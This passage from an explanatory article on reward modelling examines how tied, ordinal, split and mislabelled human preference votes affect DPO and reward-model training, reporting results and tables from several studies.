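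The method also favours one response when the votes are evenly split. A vote of 5 to 5 removes the extra push but keeps the original hard label, so training still widens the score gap in favour of whichever response the single human rater chose. A soft label of 0.5 would have pulled the scores together.

### Training on ties

Chen and colleagues tested the two tie models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. Treating two responses as a tie therefore means changing both probabilities by the same factor, up or down.

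For translation, the researchers generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they first trained a model on all the data, then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each prompt as a tie.

Adding tied pairs made ordinary DPO perform worse, because it had to treat one response in each pair as the winner. With either tie model, language models trained on both tied and clear pairs performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the original language model.

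Leaving ties out of training had a side effect. The researchers measured score gaps on new translation pairs, using one of their training settings:

| Training | Average gap on clear pairs | Average gap on tied pairs | Standard deviation on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao and Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
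| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The first model's average gap on ties is close to zero only because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In most tied pairs, it scored one of two nearly equal translations much higher than the other. A developer who drops ties from the data may therefore get a model that gives tied translations very different scores.

Training with ties and the matching loss made the model better at identifying ties but worse at identifying clear preferences. When Rao and Kupper's formula was used to classify new pairs, the model trained only on clear pairs identified 87.1 per cent of clear preferences and 33.1 per cent of ties. The model trained with ties and the matching loss identified 74.5 per cent of clear preferences and 71.7 per cent of ties. All these ties came from automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with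 human ties, some of which come from raters who couldn't compare the responses.

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) used Rao and Kupper's model with a threshold of 0.5. They trained models on sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties, counting a pair as a tie if GPT-4 gave both responses the same quality score. They tested the models on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a language model grades out of 10.

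The best share of ties differed between models. Mistral-7B scored highest with no ties, at 6.74, and fell to 6.24 when 30 per cent of pairs were ties. Llama 3 8B scored 6.74 with no ties and peaked at 6.91 when 20 per cent were ties. The number of pairs stayed the same, so each added tie replaced a clear preference.

Mistral scored higher with the new loss than with ordinary DPO (6.74 against 6.46) even when the data had no ties. Without ties, the new loss is the same as DPO with a constant margin of 0.5, so this improvement can't come from ties.

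Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena:

| Training | Accuracy at predicting preferences | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no ties | 77.47% | 5.50 |
| DPO, 17% ties | 76.33% | 5.71 |
| Tie model, no ties | 76.80% | 5.52 |
| Tie model, 17% ties | 78.47% | 5.83 |

Once the data included ties, the tie model did best on both MT Bench and accuracy. Adding ties also raised ordinary DPO's MT Bench score but lowered its accuracy. The differences in accuracy are only one or two points, and each figure would have a margin of error of about two points on a test set of 1,500 pairs, the size of the study's main one.

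### Do finer labels make tie models unnecessary?

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that developers don't need tie models because a reward model has to capture which responses people prefer, not predict how often they will call a tie. They propose storing a tie as 0.5 and a slight preference as a number between 0.5 and 1, and keeping the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With a tie model, the developer has to choose a threshold, and would have to choose more for finer scales.

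The argument by Liu, Pan and colleagues depends on the labels being right on average. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, raters' labels for this pair must average 0.8. With labels of 1 for A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for B, this could happen if 60 per cent of raters chose A and 40 per cent called a tie. They prove that, under this condition, any finer set of labels is statistically at least as good as a choice between A and B, because the labels vary less around the same average.

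Real raters may not meet the condition. In the Rao and Kupper example with a gap of 1, ordinary Bradley-Terry raters would choose A 73 per cent of the time, but wins plus half the ties come to only 68 per cent. The researchers suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer the response. This gives the label a clear numerical meaning but changes the question, because a rater who slightly prefers the long necklace answer may believe that most people would choose the short one.

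The researchers tested the idea on simulated labels. They used a large reward model to estimate a probability for each pair, converted the probabilities into labels of different precision, and trained two small models on these labels. The table shows the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models that uses different data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
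| A, tie or B | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On data like the training set, the differences were all below one percentage point. The simulated labels were right on average by design, so the results show what ties could contribute if raters used them that way.

In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Training only on ties failed, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score. Smaller shares produced mixed results on RewardBench. Gemma scored 83.2 per cent with no ties, 84.9 per cent with a quarter and 82.4 per cent with three-quarters, while Llama scored 76.6, 76.7 and 77.5 per cent at the same shares.

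*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports that small language models allowed to call ties produced better-aligned models than large language models or human experts who had to pick a winner. The small models could call a tie when they couldn't reliably distinguish two responses, and the training method modelled these ties explicitly. The paper concludes that respecting the limits of a labeler's judgement matters more than using a more capable labeler.

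This comparison changes the labeler, the answer options and the training loss together, so it doesn't show that small models judge better than experts, who might have done better still with a tie option. The method also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad". An ordinary preference loss can't use that distinction, so the training objective needs a term that depends on more than the difference between the two responses' scores.

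### Distinguishing a split vote from a tie

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can detect pairs of responses on which raters disagree. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either one combined label per pair or every rater's answer. Ideally, a model would score the two responses far apart when raters agreed and close together when they were divided.

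The reward models scored the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when raters were divided as when they agreed. One model, trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores from 1 to 5, gave an average gap of 1.57 when raters agreed, 1.22 when they were divided, and 1.34 when they had significant preferences for opposite responses.

Training on every answer made the Bradley-Terry models less confident in general but didn't help them separate agreed pairs from divided ones. On MultiPref, the average probability for the model's favoured response fell from 79 to 67 per cent on agreed pairs, and from 66 to 58 per cent on pairs that most raters had called a tie. Soft labels record how split the vote was on the training pairs, but on a new pair the model has to predict the split from the text, and it may have learned only that people disagree fairly often.

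Zhang and colleagues measured this separation with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Random guessing scores 0.5. For the standard models, they treated a smaller gap as a sign of division.

| Reward model | Accuracy on MultiPref | AUROC on MultiPref | Accuracy on HelpSteer2 | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
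|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every answer | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The last two rows show distributional reward models, which predict the spread of people's opinions of a response. Their AUROC was about 0.16 higher than that of the standard models on each dataset.

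The mean-and-variance model gives each response an average score and a variance, which measures how much raters disagree about it. It uses these to calculate a bell curve for the difference between two responses' scores. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of raters who give that answer, and training adjusts the curve to match the actual shares.

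This model can represent the difference between a tie and a divided public. Suppose the average difference is 0 for two pairs, but opinions vary much more about the second:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Less than 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

During training, the model also assumes that a rater's opinions of the two responses are more closely related when more raters called a tie. Someone who reads two nearly identical answers will probably like or dislike both.

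The other distributional model predicts what share of raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It multiplies the probabilities of a 1 and a 5, so a response counts as divisive if both scores are likely.

An older method that also predicts a mean and variance ignored ties and how strong preferences were. Its accuracy on MultiPref was only 53.3 per cent, and its AUROC 0.549. Zhang and colleagues changed other parts of the method, but the comparison suggests that ties and the strength of preferences help a model learn how opinions vary.

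The best AUROC, 0.648, is modest. If a developer removed every pair the model flagged as divisive, many of the removed pairs would be ones people agree on. The model would be more useful for choosing which pairs to send to additional raters.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Some split votes reflect mistakes, and a dataset with one vote per pair doesn't show which labels are wrong. Wu, whose swap experiment tested whether people notice a changed choice, also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu randomly reversed up to half of the labels in 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's data, then used the pairs to train DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion).

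For DeBERTa, the average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the test set halved when 16.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. For Gemma, it halved at 32.6 per cent. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed, and DeBERTa was still above 61 per cent accurate with 30 per cent reversed.

The cross-entropy loss explains most of this pattern. Suppose 75 per cent of raters prefer the short necklace answer, and the developer then reverses some of the labels at random:

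| Labels reversed | Share of labels for the short answer | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap halves when about 23 per cent of the labels are wrong, a rate between Wu's two figures, but the short answer still scores higher until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it is a poor way to detect random errors. But a smaller gap isn't necessarily a fault, because a model trained on less reliable labels should be less confident.

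Other measurements are better evidence of harm. Reversing 10 per cent of the training labels changed which response DeBERTa scored higher in 11 per cent of test pairs. Accuracy fell by less than a point, so some of these changes must have corrected wrong predictions. Reversing 30 per cent of the labels also raised the correlation between score and response length from 0.16 to 0.29.

Wu then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the model trained on the original labels. By these scores, choosing with a more corrupted model brought less improvement, and a model trained with half the labels reversed did no better than picking at random. Each corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of responses, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only those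 scores could mistake the rise for progress.

Which pairs had errors mattered more than how many did. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest score gaps left the reward signal mostly intact, while reversing the 30 per cent with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa's preferences changed on 23 per cent of test pairs in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. Wu concludes that errors are especially harmful on close pairs, which are also the pairs raters are most likely to be unsure about.

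The loss formula alone doesn't predict this. When a model already scores one response 3 points higher, a reversed label pushes against that gap with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.50 when the scores are equal. Perhaps the obvious pairs resemble one another, so the remaining correct labels can compensate for the reversed ones, while the close pairs teach finer distinctions that the model can't learn elsewhere. The test was also harsher than ordinary guessing, because Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs, whereas raters who guessed would get about half of them right.

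Methods for correcting noisy labels often assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, proposes a version of DPO in which the chance of a reversed label depends on the pair. That fits human mistakes better, but the method must estimate which labels are likely to be wrong from data that contains the mistakes.

### Are ambiguous pairs worth training on?

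Results conflict on whether ambiguous pairs help. Chen and colleagues found that near-ties made ordinary DPO worse, and Meta discards slight preferences. But OpenAI found that low-confidence labels on summaries were worth keeping. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that with a limited budget for labels, labeling pairs with small margins generally worked better than labeling pairs with large margins or random pairs.

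Part of the conflict comes from the word "ambiguous", because a pair can be ambiguous to the model but easy for a person to judge. Suppose a model gives equal scores to two explanations of a medicine's dose, and a pharmacist sees at once that one is wrong. Her label gives the model new information, whereas a label on a pair it already predicts correctly adds little, so labelling close pairs can be efficient. But if the pharmacist also found the two explanations equally good, forcing her to choose might add only noise.

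The same distinction applies to reasoning tasks. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) keeps unclear pairs for the later stages of training, because the rejected solution in such a pair follows a sophisticated but flawed argument. These pairs are hard to judge but have a correct answer, so the reasons for using them don't apply to two necklace answers that differ only in style.

How a developer labels the pair also matters. Chen and colleagues found that near-ties did harm when the data labeled one response the winner, but not when the loss treated them as ties. However, Mistral's MT Bench scores fell as Guo and colleagues added ties, even with a tie model. A tie indicates only that two scores should be close, so it may be a poor replacement for a clear preference when the number of pairs is fixed. Including ties that raters have already supplied has less of a downside.

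A tie label can also be wrong. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes ties that reflect equal quality from ties that hide a real difference. In one set of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, both human annotators preferred the same response in 91. If a language model judge labelled those pairs as ties, a reward model trained on its labels would score the two responses in each pair closer together than people's judgements justify.

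Human raters call ties at very different rates. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of experts' aesthetic judgements, individual tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7 per cent. Experts who called more ties agreed less with the group's ranking, and the study suggests that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. Some of that lower agreement may be automatic, because a rater who calls many ties provides less information about the order. But a single tie threshold for all raters would treat a tie from someone who almost never calls one the same as a tie from someone who calls them in a quarter of comparisons.
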